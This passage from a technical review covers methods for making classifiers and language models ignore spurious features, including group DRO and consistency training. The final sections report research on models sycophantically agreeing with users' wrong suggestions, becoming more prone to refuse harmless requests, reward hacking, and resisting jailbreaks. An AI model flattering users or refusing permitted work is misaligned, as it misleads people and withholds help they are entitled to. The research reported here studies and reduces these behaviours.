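Adding the penalty to reweighting raised the AUC by 0.06 after the shift and lowered it by 0.01 without the shift. The comparison with plain training is harder to interpret, because plain training scored well below reweighting even when the association stayed the same and the shortcut should have helped it. Its standard errors were above 0.06 in both columns, so some runs may have trained badly.

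### Zero penalty without invariance

A model can satisfy the right independence condition exactly and still respond to Z. Suppose lesions also have even or uneven colouring, which agrees with the diagnosis 80% of the time and is independent of border and ink given the diagnosis. A predictor could follow the border when ink is present and the colouring when it is absent. It would label 80% of lesions correctly for every combination of ink and diagnosis, so its conditional penalty would be zero. But adding or removing ink would change the predicted label for the 32% of lesions whose border and colouring disagree.

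This predictor's accuracy would still be 80% at every causally compatible clinic, because constant accuracy requires only independence given the label. The developer would be protected against that kind of shift, but ink could still change a diagnosis. If the developer had promised that it never would, only a stress test would reveal the failure.

Fawkes and Evans prove that, for a yes-or-no predictor that isn't constant, no set of independence conditions guarantees any minimum chance that the prediction stays the same when Z changes. Their proof shows only what the conditions allow, and training may tend to find simpler predictors. In the review experiments, models with a lower value of the matching penalty generally did change their predictions less under edits.

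Veitch and colleagues add that independence can be misleading when the training data lack some values of Z, or when the causal graph omits a common cause of Z and the input. For example, clinics that use ink might also have dimmer lighting. If ink raises a model's scores and dim lighting lowers them by the same amount, the scores will look independent of ink.

### Models that fit the training data perfectly

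Large networks can often fit every training example, and a penalty computed on the training data then loses its effect. If a network outputs 1 for every melanoma in the training set and 0 for every benign mole, its outputs don't vary with ink once the diagnosis is fixed, so the conditional penalty is zero no matter how the network treats new pictures.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in one setting no method of choosing among perfectly fitting models can solve this problem. Each label y is +1 or −1, and each input is a long vector,

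x = y × μ_c + θ × y × μ_s + noise.

Here μ_c is the core signal and μ_s is a spurious signal orthogonal to it. θ, which lies between −1 and 1, sets the direction and strength of the spurious correlation. The training data come from two environments, one with θ = 1 and the other with a different θ. The inputs have many more dimensions than the training set has examples. A classifier's robust error is its highest error over all θ from −1 to 1.

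For suitable signal strengths, noise levels and dimensions, each of these statements holds with at least 99% probability:

- A two-stage method finds a classifier whose robust error is below any target chosen in advance.
- A simple average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label, gives a classifier that fits all of them.
- Any classifier that fits all the training examples by at least a set margin has a robust error of at least 50%, whatever method produced it. The margin can be arbitrarily small, but the signal strengths depend on it.

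The reason is easiest to see when θ = 0 in the second environment. With so many dimensions, any classifier learned from the data behaves like a weighted sum of the training examples. The noise in one example is almost unrelated to the noise in another, so fitting the examples from the first environment requires giving them positive weight overall. Each of these examples also contributes some of the spurious signal, and nothing in the second environment cancels it. If the classifier relies on the spurious signal at least as much as on the core signal, its error is 50% or more when θ = −1. A perfectly fitting classifier that uses only μ_c exists, but no method can identify it from the training data.

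The two-stage method fits a separate classifier to half of the data from each environment. It then uses the other half to learn two weights for combining the classifiers' outputs, and requires the average combined output for positive examples to be equal in both environments. Two weights are too few to memorise the data, so the requirement constrains the result. When θ is 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, the requirement makes the method rely almost entirely on the second environment's classifier, which has learned no spurious signal.

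In simulations, Wald and colleagues compared this two-stage method with an MMD penalty, IRM, group DRO and others. The other methods had lower robust error than plain training when the inputs had few dimensions, but lost this advantage as the number of dimensions grew and they began to fit the training data perfectly. On Waterbirds, a penalty for unequal rates of missed positives on the two backgrounds stopped working once a linear model had about 1,000 features and could fit the training set. When applied in the second stage instead, the penalty reduced the gap by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

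The theorem covers linear classifiers and shows only that such difficult settings exist, so it doesn't rule out an invariant network that fits its training data. Wald and colleagues also exclude invariances that a developer can build in through data augmentation. Their results still give developers a reason to measure the penalty on held-out data. To choose λ, Makar and colleagues compute the penalty on five held-out parts of the data, reject any model whose average penalty differs significantly from zero, and keep the best performer among the rest. With only five values, the test can miss a small dependence on Z.

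## Group distributionally robust optimisation

A causal penalty works only if the developer knows which independence condition fits the data. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) needs a record of Z but no causal graph. It minimises the loss on whichever group the model does worst on. Each combination of label and Z usually forms one group, so the worked example has four: 450 melanomas with ink, 50 melanomas without ink, 50 benign moles with ink and 450 benign moles without ink. The model does not take the group as an input, so nobody has to record Z once the model is in use.

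### Why the worst mixture is a single group

All distributionally robust methods begin with an uncertainty set, the collection of possible test distributions against which the developer wants protection. Training then looks for the model whose highest loss over the set is as low as possible. One common set contains every distribution within some distance of the training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that such a broad set can include implausible distributions and make the model too pessimistic. Group DRO lets only the proportions of the groups change. If P_g is the distribution of examples in group g and there are m groups, the uncertainty set contains every mixture

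q_1 P_1 + q_2 P_2 + … + q_m P_m,

where the shares q_g are zero or more and add up to 1.

A model's loss on a mixture is the weighted average of its group losses, with the shares as weights. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so the highest loss over all mixtures is

max over g of L_g,

where L_g is the loss on group g. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. To find the worst case over infinitely many clinics, the developer needs only four numbers.

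The ink predictor is always right on the two large groups and always wrong on the two small ones, so it would misclassify every case at a clinic that sees only unmarked melanomas. The border predictor is wrong on 20% of each group, so its error rate is 20% on any mixture of the groups.

The same holds for cross-entropy, the loss that developers usually minimise. The highest of the four group losses is at least as large as their average, which is the loss on data with equal numbers from each group, where ink is unrelated to the diagnosis. The border predictor has the lowest possible loss on such data, 0.50, so no model can have a worst-group loss below 0.50. The border predictor's loss is 0.50 in every group, so it reaches this limit, and any model that uses ink has a higher worst-group loss.

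| Model | Average training loss | Loss on the two large groups | Loss on the two small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-fitted model using border and ink | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.67 |
| Border predictor | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Plain training chooses the first row and group DRO the second.

### The algorithm

Computing every group's loss on the full dataset before each adjustment of the model would be slow. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a weight q_g for each group, which starts at 1/m, and repeat these steps:

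1. Choose a group at random, with equal chances, and then a random example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss ℓ on that example.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q × ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
4. Divide all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Adjust the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

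In practice, each step uses a minibatch instead of a single example.

Suppose the current model is the well-fitted one in the table, all four weights are 0.25 and η_q is 0.1. The algorithm draws a melanoma with an irregular border and no ink. The model gives it a 31% chance of being melanoma, so the loss is 1.18. The group's weight becomes 0.25 × exp(0.118) = 0.281, which brings the total to 1.031. Dividing by this total gives unmarked melanomas a weight of 0.273 and each other group 0.242. If the algorithm had drawn an inked melanoma with an irregular border, the loss would have been only 0.03 and that group's weight would have risen to 0.2505.

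Over many steps, the small groups gain weight and the model relies less on ink. Once all four losses are equal, no group gains weight relative to the others, on average. An earlier algorithm emphasised the group with the worst average loss at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their gradual updates also allow a proof that, if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the gap between the worst-group loss and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so for them the proof is only a reason to expect sensible behaviour.

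### Results on birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets in which the smallest group makes up about 1% of the training data. They created Waterbirds for this purpose, with 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background.

| Dataset | Label | Z | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 water birds on land |
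| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MNLI (also called MultiNLI) | Entailment, contradiction or neither | Whether the hypothesis has a negation word | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |

They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the images and BERT on the sentences. The next table gives worst-group test accuracy under four training regimes. Each cell lists plain training first and group DRO second.

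| Training regime | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, until the model fits the training data | 60.0%, 76.9% | 41.1%, 41.1% | 65.7%, 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3%, 84.6% | 37.8%, 86.7% | Not helpful |
| Early stopping | 6.7%, 86.0% | 25.0%, 88.3% | 66.0%, 77.7% |
| Best settings for each method | 63.7%, 91.4% | 47.8%, 88.9% | 66.4%, 77.7% |

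Group DRO's lead in the early-stopping results is large partly because the baseline is weak. The image models trained for only one pass through the data, and plain training had learned little about the rare groups by then. For the last row, the researchers chose each method's settings by its accuracy on validation data. Group DRO still led by 27.7 points on Waterbirds, 41.1 on CelebA and 11.3 on MNLI, but it lowered average accuracy by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points.

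Tuning was easier on Waterbirds than usual because its validation set has as many birds on the unusual background as on the usual one. A validation set held out from the training data would have very few examples from the rare groups.

### Why zero training loss removes the effect

With standard settings, both methods classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly in every group. If a model's loss is zero on every training example, its average loss and worst-group loss are both zero. The model then minimises both objectives, so group DRO does not favour a different one. The algorithm also stops making changes, because exp(η_q × 0) = 1 leaves the group weights the same and the gradient is zero.

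In the worked example, a large network could learn to classify lesions by ink and memorise the 100 exceptions. Its training loss would be zero in all four groups, but it would misclassify a new unmarked melanoma. The interpolation theorem of Wald and colleagues covers an extreme version, in which every classifier that fits the training data is unreliable.

Strong regularisation prevents memorisation. One form adds λ times the squared size of the parameters to the loss. Sagawa and colleagues raised λ from its usual value of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. Early stopping has a similar effect because it ends training before the network can memorise exceptions. A model that can't fit every training example makes some errors, and the objective determines which examples it gets wrong. Under the strong penalty on Waterbirds, worst-group training accuracy was only 35.7% with plain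 training, compared with 97.5% with group DRO. This difference carried over to the test data.

Regularisation without group DRO hurt the rare groups. On Waterbirds, it lowered the worst-group accuracy of plain training from 60.0% to 21.3%, because the model stopped memorising exceptions in the training data, including those that resembled new ones. Group DRO's lead of 16.9 points on Waterbirds under standard settings doesn't fit the explanation perfectly. The training loss there was close to zero but not exactly so, and the two methods probably followed different training trajectories to reach it.

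### Adjusting for group size

Even a regularised model overfits small groups more than large ones. In the Waterbirds experiment with the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore minimise

max over g of (L_g + C/√n_g),

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant that the developer tunes. The added term estimates how much the group's loss will rise on new data.

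With C = 1, the term is 0.14 for a group of 50 and 0.05 for a group of 450. If both groups have a training loss of 0.50, the small group counts as the worse one, and training continues to favour it until its loss is about 0.09 below the large group's. In plain training, the same terms would only add a constant to the average loss, which would not affect the learned model.

The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points. On CelebA, where overfitting varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points. Too large a C favours the small groups to the detriment of the large ones.

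In the worked example, an unnecessary adjustment would replace the model's dependence on ink with a small dependence in the opposite direction. The small groups are unmarked melanomas and inked benign moles, so a model can lower their loss by treating ink as evidence against melanoma. With C = 1 and no overfitting, group DRO would give a lesion with an irregular border an 82% chance of melanoma without ink and 78% with it.

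### What the guarantee covers

If a model's expected loss is at most L in every group, it is also at most L on any mixture of those groups. This bound holds under any change in how often ink accompanies melanoma or in the share of lesions that are melanomas, provided the distribution within each group stays the same. It holds whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label.

The guarantee concerns true group losses, which the developer can only estimate. If a model correctly classifies 80% of 50 held-out unmarked melanomas, the standard error of its estimated accuracy on this group is 5.7 percentage points.

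The guarantee does not cover changes inside a group, such as a new camera that blurs the borders, or groups missing from training, because the developer cannot compute a loss for those groups. Recording only "ink" or "no ink" also hides new values of Z, since it puts green ink in the same group as violet.

Good accuracy in every group doesn't imply counterfactual invariance either. The predictor that switches between border and colouring depending on the ink does equally well in all four groups, so the developer still needs a stress test to detect its dependence on ink.

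Group DRO can tolerate wrong group labels if the errors are random and not too common. Suppose 10% of the ink records in the worked example are wrong. The group recorded as unmarked melanomas then contains 45 that are truly unmarked and 45 that have ink. The group recorded as inked benign moles has a matching mixture. Across these two groups, ink does not help predict the diagnosis, so group DRO can put most of its weight on them and still arrive at the border predictor. If 20% of the records are wrong, 69% of the recorded unmarked melanomas have ink, and the model's confidence begins to depend on ink. Above an error rate of about 31%, ink would determine the predicted labels.

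Sagawa and colleagues tried a harder case on CelebA. They withheld the gender labels and gave the method a related attribute, wearing lipstick, along with four attributes, such as eyeglasses, that were not the source of the problem. These five attributes and hair colour produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using gender itself and 37.8% with plain training.

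*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) compared groupings on four datasets and found that some improved on the baseline while others lowered worst-group accuracy.

### Allowing for shifts inside a group

A small group in the training data may be a poor sample of the cases it represents. The 56 water birds on land, for instance, might include few of the species a user will photograph there. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, enlarge the uncertainty set to allow for this. The group proportions can still change freely, but each group's distribution P_g can now also move to any Q_g within distance ε_g of it.

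They measure this distance between the network's internal representations of the inputs, just before its final layer. Roughly, each example may move by up to ε_g while keeping its label. A set that only reweighted existing examples could never contain a seabird if the training group had none, whereas this one can include representations that no training example produced. The radius is

ε_g = ε/√n_g,

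so a group of 50 gets three times the radius of a group of 450.

For each training example, the algorithm shifts the representation in the direction that increases the loss, up to the permitted distance ε. It then updates the group weights and the model using the loss at the shifted point. When ε = 0, the algorithm is ordinary group DRO.

To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed only the smallest group between training and test data. In Waterbirds, the water birds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training and glasses in testing. For handwritten digits with a misleading colour, they rotated the rare group's test images by 90 degrees.

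| Dataset | Group DRO, no shift inside groups | Hierarchical set, no shift | Group DRO, shift | Hierarchical set, shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 90.8% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 90.4% | 59.8% | 72.1% |
| Coloured digits | 73.1% | 73.6% | 65.9% | 71.8% |

Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell by almost 30 points under a shift involving glasses. The larger uncertainty set reduced the drop to about 18 points, which is an improvement but far from full protection. Waterbirds appears to get easier after the shift because the original dataset labels three species of land bird as water birds. With corrected labels, group DRO scored 94.1% without the shift and 91.7% with it.

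The protection covers only shifts within the chosen radius. Because the network learns its representation during training, a developer can't easily tell in advance whether a new camera or a new species lies within ε_g. Jo and colleagues give a rule for choosing ε from the data, but no rule can detect a change that the data don't reflect.

### Is balanced sampling enough?

The simplest alternative to group DRO gives every group the same weight, either by sampling all groups equally often or by discarding examples until the groups are the same size. In the worked example, equal sampling and group DRO both lead to the border predictor. The methods differ when some groups are harder than others, because equal sampling fixes the weights in advance, while group DRO adapts them to the losses.

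For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weighting gives the same model as group DRO, though finding it requires solving the group DRO problem. For neural networks, there may be no such weighting. Suppose training can produce only three models. One has losses of 0 and 1 on two groups, another has 1 and 0, and the third has 0.6 on both. Group DRO selects the third. Any fixed weighting gives at least one of the first two models a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, so minimising the weighted loss never selects the third.

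In their experiments, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 3.4 points higher than equal sampling's on Waterbirds and 5.6 points higher on CelebA, differences small enough that chance could explain part of them. On MNLI the gap was 12.9 points. Equal sampling did slightly worse there than plain training, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group.

Later comparisons found smaller differences. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), discarding examples until the groups were equal in size scored 1.7 points below group DRO on average and ran seven times faster. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists results for four image datasets, mostly from an earlier benchmark. Group DRO's lead over balanced resampling ranged from zero to 1.6 points. Its worst-group accuracy on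 Waterbirds was 78.6% in these results, compared with the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained, so the experimental setup mattered much more than the choice between these two methods.

A developer could reasonably try balanced sampling first and turn to group DRO if some groups remain much harder than others. Balancing the groups by discarding data removes most of it when the spurious correlation is strong. In the worked example it would leave 200 of the 1,000 pictures, and at 99% agreement between ink and diagnosis it would leave 20.

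### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines the features that earlier layers have extracted. Plain training may extract both border and ink but give ink too much weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) introduced deep feature reweighting, which keeps the earlier layers and retrains only the last one on a small dataset with groups of equal size. In the worked example, the original last layer would raise or lower the log-odds of melanoma by 2.2 for ink and 1.4 for the border. Retraining would reduce ink's contribution to zero and leave the border's unchanged.

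This is quick and requires group labels for only a small part of the data. It can't help if the earlier layers never learned to detect the border, which might happen when ink is much easier to recognise. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

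### Inferring the groups from a model's errors

Recording Z for every training example can be expensive. *Just Train Twice* (2021) uses a model's errors in place of Z. A developer trains one model normally, gives extra weight to the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model on the reweighted data.

The method suits the worked example because a first model that relies on ink misclassifies exactly the 50 unmarked melanomas and 50 inked benign moles. Counting each of these errors nine times makes ink unrelated to the diagnosis in the weighted data, so the second model relies on the border. But the developer has to find the right weight. If each error counts 50 times, ink agrees with the diagnosis only 15% of the time in the weighted data, and the second model treats ink as a sign of a benign mole.

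The procedure also requires the first model's errors to come from the shortcut. Suppose ink agrees with the diagnosis only 70% of the time. The first model then relies on the border, and its errors are the 200 lesions with misleading borders. Counting each of these four times makes the border uninformative, so the second model relies on ink, and the procedure has created a shortcut where there was none. A validation set that records Z would reveal this and help in choosing the weight.

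Some methods use such a validation set more directly. SSA, for example, learns from it to predict the training examples' groups, then applies group DRO. Jo and colleagues report the following worst-group accuracies.

| Method | Z recorded for training data? | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | 62.6% | 47.7% | 3.4% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 83.8% | 81.5% | 67.3% |
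| SSA | No | 89.0% | 89.8% | 71.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 90.2% | 80.7% | 59.8% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 90.6% | 89.3% | 73.1% |

Inferred groups recover most of the benefit on these benchmarks, but group labels for the validation data still matter, even for methods that don't train on them. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* reports that every method it compared did worse when the researchers chose settings by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy.

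### Results with eight examples per rare group

Benchmarks such as CelebA have over a thousand examples in their smallest group, but many medical datasets have far fewer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared correction methods on such small groups. They used five image datasets, four of them in two versions, for nine tests in total. In eight of the tests, each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. One dataset showed tissue with or without breast cancer, and the colour of the image depended on the hospital that supplied it.

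Averaged over the nine tests, worst-group accuracy was 22.3% for the original models, 35.8% after last-layer retraining and 48.4% after group DRO. Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average, 63.4%. This method edits an image until the model's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the true label has changed. If it hasn't, the method adds the edited image to the training data with its original label. In these experiments, the teacher was a model trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so the method used information that the others lacked.

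The study probably understates what group DRO can do, because Delzer and Bender applied it to already trained models instead of training with it from the start. Most of these models already classified every training image correctly, so group DRO had little training loss left to redistribute. Last-layer retraining had the same problem. It also reused training images, although its developers recommend using new ones.

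With two validation images per rare group, choosing settings was close to guesswork. A model that gets half of a group right has a 25% chance of classifying both images correctly, so among many candidates some will do so by luck. On one CelebA task, group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with inferred labels that were often wrong. Because the settings were chosen so unreliably, this difference is not good evidence that wrong labels help.

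Delzer and Bender inferred those labels by clustering heat maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction. In four of the nine tests, they couldn't obtain usable labels even though they knew what Z was. On one version of the tissue images, replacing the true labels with inferred ones reduced group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 75.6% to 38.6%, below the uncorrected model's 42.1%. For small datasets, spending money on recording Z and collecting more of the rare cases may therefore help more than a better algorithm.

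### Worst-group methods for language models

Developers of language models have adapted the worst-group objective to several kinds of groups. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines groups by how a user phrases a question. Its finance benchmark has 60 questions, each phrased in 24 ways by varying the language, the user's apparent financial literacy and wealth, and whether the question contains a misconception. A good answer should include the same key information for every phrasing, which is close to an invariance requirement.

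The method leaves the model unchanged and chooses among 55 system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. It assigns a weight to each prompt to minimise the worst expected score over groups and quality measures, while keeping the average score within 0.5% of the best single prompt's. If one prompt has losses of 1 and 3 on two phrasings and another has 3 and 1, using each half the time gives an expected loss of 2 on both, although any single user still gets an answer with a loss of 1 or 3.

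Across five models and two subjects, the worst score improved by 13.7% on average and the overall mean by 13.1%, compared with using no such prompt. The weakest phrasings therefore gained little more than the rest. The method improved answers overall, but these averages don't show that it made them much less dependent on phrasing.

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, apply the idea to training a model on maths problems by reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes successful attempts more likely. If all problems are treated alike, much of the effort goes to those the model can already solve, so they group problems by how often the model has recently found a correct answer in eight attempts. A problem moves to another group as the model improves.

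One version of their method gives more weight to groups with a high average loss, and the weights grow exponentially with the loss, as in the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues. Another version keeps the average at four attempts per problem but redistributes the attempts across groups. Their analysis suggests making the number of attempts proportional to the square root of the variance in the training signal. If two equally common groups have variances of 1 and 9, they should get two and six attempts per problem, respectively.

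The researchers trained three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Reweighting raised the share of test problems solved at least once in eight attempts from 50.7% to 55.7% for the smallest model, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the middle one and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the largest. Redistributing attempts gave similar gains. They report each run at its best checkpoint, which may inflate all the scores somewhat.

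These groups direct effort towards problems the model can still learn from. They don't encode any invariance, because difficulty is not an irrelevant attribute and the method doesn't record one. Problems on which a shortcut fails may end up in the difficult groups and gain weight, much as errors do in Just Train Twice, but so may problems that are simply hard. To make a model ignore a hint in the question, for example, a developer would have to record whether the hint was right and use that to define the groups.

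## Training language models and reward models to ignore irrelevant features

Consistency training can teach a language model to ignore irrelevant cues (Z), such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B, without a record of which cues were right. The developer writes each prompt twice, once without the cue (the clean prompt) and once with it. The model answers the clean prompt, and training then pushes it to respond the same way to the cued prompt. Averaging over edited inputs at prediction time has a similar aim, but consistency training changes the model itself, so nobody has to edit users' prompts.

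Because the target is the model's own answer, a wrong answer to the clean prompt becomes a wrong target. The result also depends on which version the developer treats as clean. If the developer applied the method to the well-fitted model in the worked example, using the pictures without ink as the clean versions, perfect consistency training would make the model treat every lesion as unmarked. Its flip rate would be zero, but it would call every lesion benign, just as it would if the developer painted out the ink before each prediction.

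### Matching outputs or activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare two versions of the method. The output-level version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), is ordinary fine-tuning on unusual targets. The original model writes an answer y to the clean prompt, and training minimises

−Σ_t log p_θ(y_t | cued prompt, y_1, …, y_(t−1)),

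where y_t is the t-th token (a word or part of a word) and p_θ is the probability that the model in training assigns to it. The loss is low when the model is likely to write its original answer despite the cue.

The activation-level version, activation consistency training (ACT), compares internal computations instead of answers. At every layer, a language model represents each token as a long vector, called an activation. ACT minimises

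average over t and l of ‖h_θ(cued prompt; t, l) − h_0(clean prompt; t, l)‖²,

where h is the activation at token t and layer l, and h_0 comes from a frozen copy of the original model. The average covers only the tokens with which both prompts end, since the cue has no counterpart in the clean prompt. Training on every position made the model behave erratically.

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked that matching activations could work. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on cued prompts while overwriting its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% without the overwriting. Overwriting a single layer raised the rate to only 65%, which suggested the loss should cover all layers.

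### Results on sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken view. Irpan and colleagues trained five models on multiple-choice questions in which the user preferred a wrong answer, then tested them on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Each cell below shows the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, then its accuracy on MMLU without suggestions.

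| Model | Original | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9%, 61.0% | 61.7%, 61.6% | 64.0%, 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4%, 76.9% | 80.0%, 78.7% | 82.4%, 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1%, 65.9% | 74.0%, 66.0% | 73.3%, 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8%, 81.4% | 79.5%, 82.3% | 80.1%, 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 90.3% | 89.2%, 89.1% | 86.7%, 87.8% |

The four open models improved by 10 to 15 points with little change in ordinary accuracy, except that Gemma 2 2B lost 2.4 points under ACT. Gemini 2.5 Flash, less sycophantic to begin with, improved by only 3.2 points under BCT and 0.7 under ACT, the latter within sampling error. Both methods slightly lowered its ordinary accuracy.

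It was important to train each model on its own answers. Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4% when the researchers instead trained it on answers that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the same cued prompts. In other experiments, consistency training also made models better at resisting disguised requests for harmful content, though some models became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

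Irpan and colleagues note that the method assumes the model behaves well on clean prompts, and that if it doesn't, the training could make it consistently unsafe. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, found that the consistency methods they tested reduced reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) but increased sycophancy. The increase was largest in base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, and almost absent in instruction-tuned ones. They recommend safety tests after any consistency training.

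### Four methods and two kinds of cue

Every suggestion in Irpan and colleagues' test was wrong, so a model could do well by ignoring every suggestion. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) asked whether trained models still follow correct suggestions and whether the training works when the cue moves. They compared BCT and ACT with two newer methods on Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

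*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) introduced attention consistency training (AttCT). Each attention head in a language model distributes weight over earlier tokens, which determines how much it draws on each one. AttCT penalises the difference between these distributions on clean and cued prompts, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The other, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 128 times with the cue and 128 times without it. A sampled answer to the cued prompt earns the reward

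r = −(p − p_ref) × (y − p),

where p and p_ref are the shares of answers that give the suggested letter with and without the cue, and y is 1 if this answer gives that letter and 0 otherwise. If the cue raises the share from 20% to 60%, an answer that follows it earns −0.4 × 0.4 = −0.16 and any other answer earns 0.24. Once the two shares match, every reward is zero.

All four methods used the same 1,213 training questions, each preceded by a cue suggesting an answer. The suggested answer was right for 239 of them. Gupta and colleagues measured how often a wrong cue made a model give the suggested answer, counting only questions the model got right without a cue. They tested the type of cue used in training and five others, such as misleading worked examples and a wrong answer planted earlier in the conversation.

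| Training | Gemma, trained cue | Gemma, other cues | Llama, trained cue | Llama, other cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| BCT | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| ACT | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
| AttCT | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| RMCT | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

Every method made the trained cue less effective, but the benefit carried over only partly to other cues. RMCT's lead on Gemma is partly an artefact of the trained model's preference for D, which it answered 54% of the time when no cue was present. A model that favours D appears to resist every cue for another letter. On Llama, RMCT kept a clear lead after the researchers corrected for such preferences.

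To test correct cues, they took questions that a model got wrong without a cue, both before and after training. For each question, they suggested either the correct answer or a wrong answer that the model had not given. The table shows how often the model gave the suggested answer before and after training.

| Training | Gemma, correct cue | Gemma, wrong cue | Llama, correct cue | Llama, wrong cue |
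|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| ACT | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| AttCT | 66% → 12% | 59% → 8% | 66% → 21% | 56% → 17% |
| RMCT | 61% → 11% | 56% → 4% | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Consistency training reduced the influence of correct cues about as much as that of wrong ones, which removed most of the benefit of correct cues. It didn't remove a strong ability to judge suggestions, because even before training the models followed correct cues at most 10 points more often than wrong ones.

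Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions before each experiment, and 14 of the 27 outcomes they scored matched those predictions. They correctly predicted that every method would weaken correct cues in every training run. They wrongly predicted that, on Gemma, BCT would carry over best to new cues and every method would at least halve the effect of the trained cue. AttCT reduced that effect by slightly less than half. The comparison in the table above was exploratory, so they made no prediction about it. The file of predictions has no independent timestamps.

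Both models are small by 2026 standards and answered with only a letter, without reasoning. A larger model that reasons about a suggestion might judge it better. But Gupta and colleagues cite Tang and Khanna (2026), who trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models on targets equivalent to BCT's and found that the models then agreed less often with users who were right.

### Moving the cue

In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues placed the same cues at different points in the prompt. The table shows how much each method reduced the influence of wrong cues. A negative figure means the cue became more influential.

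| Training | Gemma, before the question | Gemma, just after the options | Llama, before the question | Llama, just after the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCT | 95.1% | 40.3% | 72.0% | −15.2% |
| ACT | 92.0% | 12.7% | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| AttCT | 91.2% | 6.4% | 92.0% | 7.4% |
| RMCT | 92.4% | 54.2% | 97.3% | 74.7% |

The effect mostly disappeared when the cue came after the answer options, except for RMCT on Llama. RMCT's result on Gemma again depends on its preference for D, and under a stricter count that allows for this, the reduction just after the options is only 18%. Late cues were stronger before training, but this doesn't explain the pattern, because among cues that the original Llama model followed about equally often, ACT removed 82% of the influence of those before the options and 17% of the influence of those after them. Position mattered more than phrasing, since new wordings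 made little difference.

This may be partly because a language model processes text from left to right. A cue at the front can change the model's internal representation of the question and the options, and ACT and AttCT train the model to undo that change. A cue after the options cannot affect that representation, and the training data contained no such cues.

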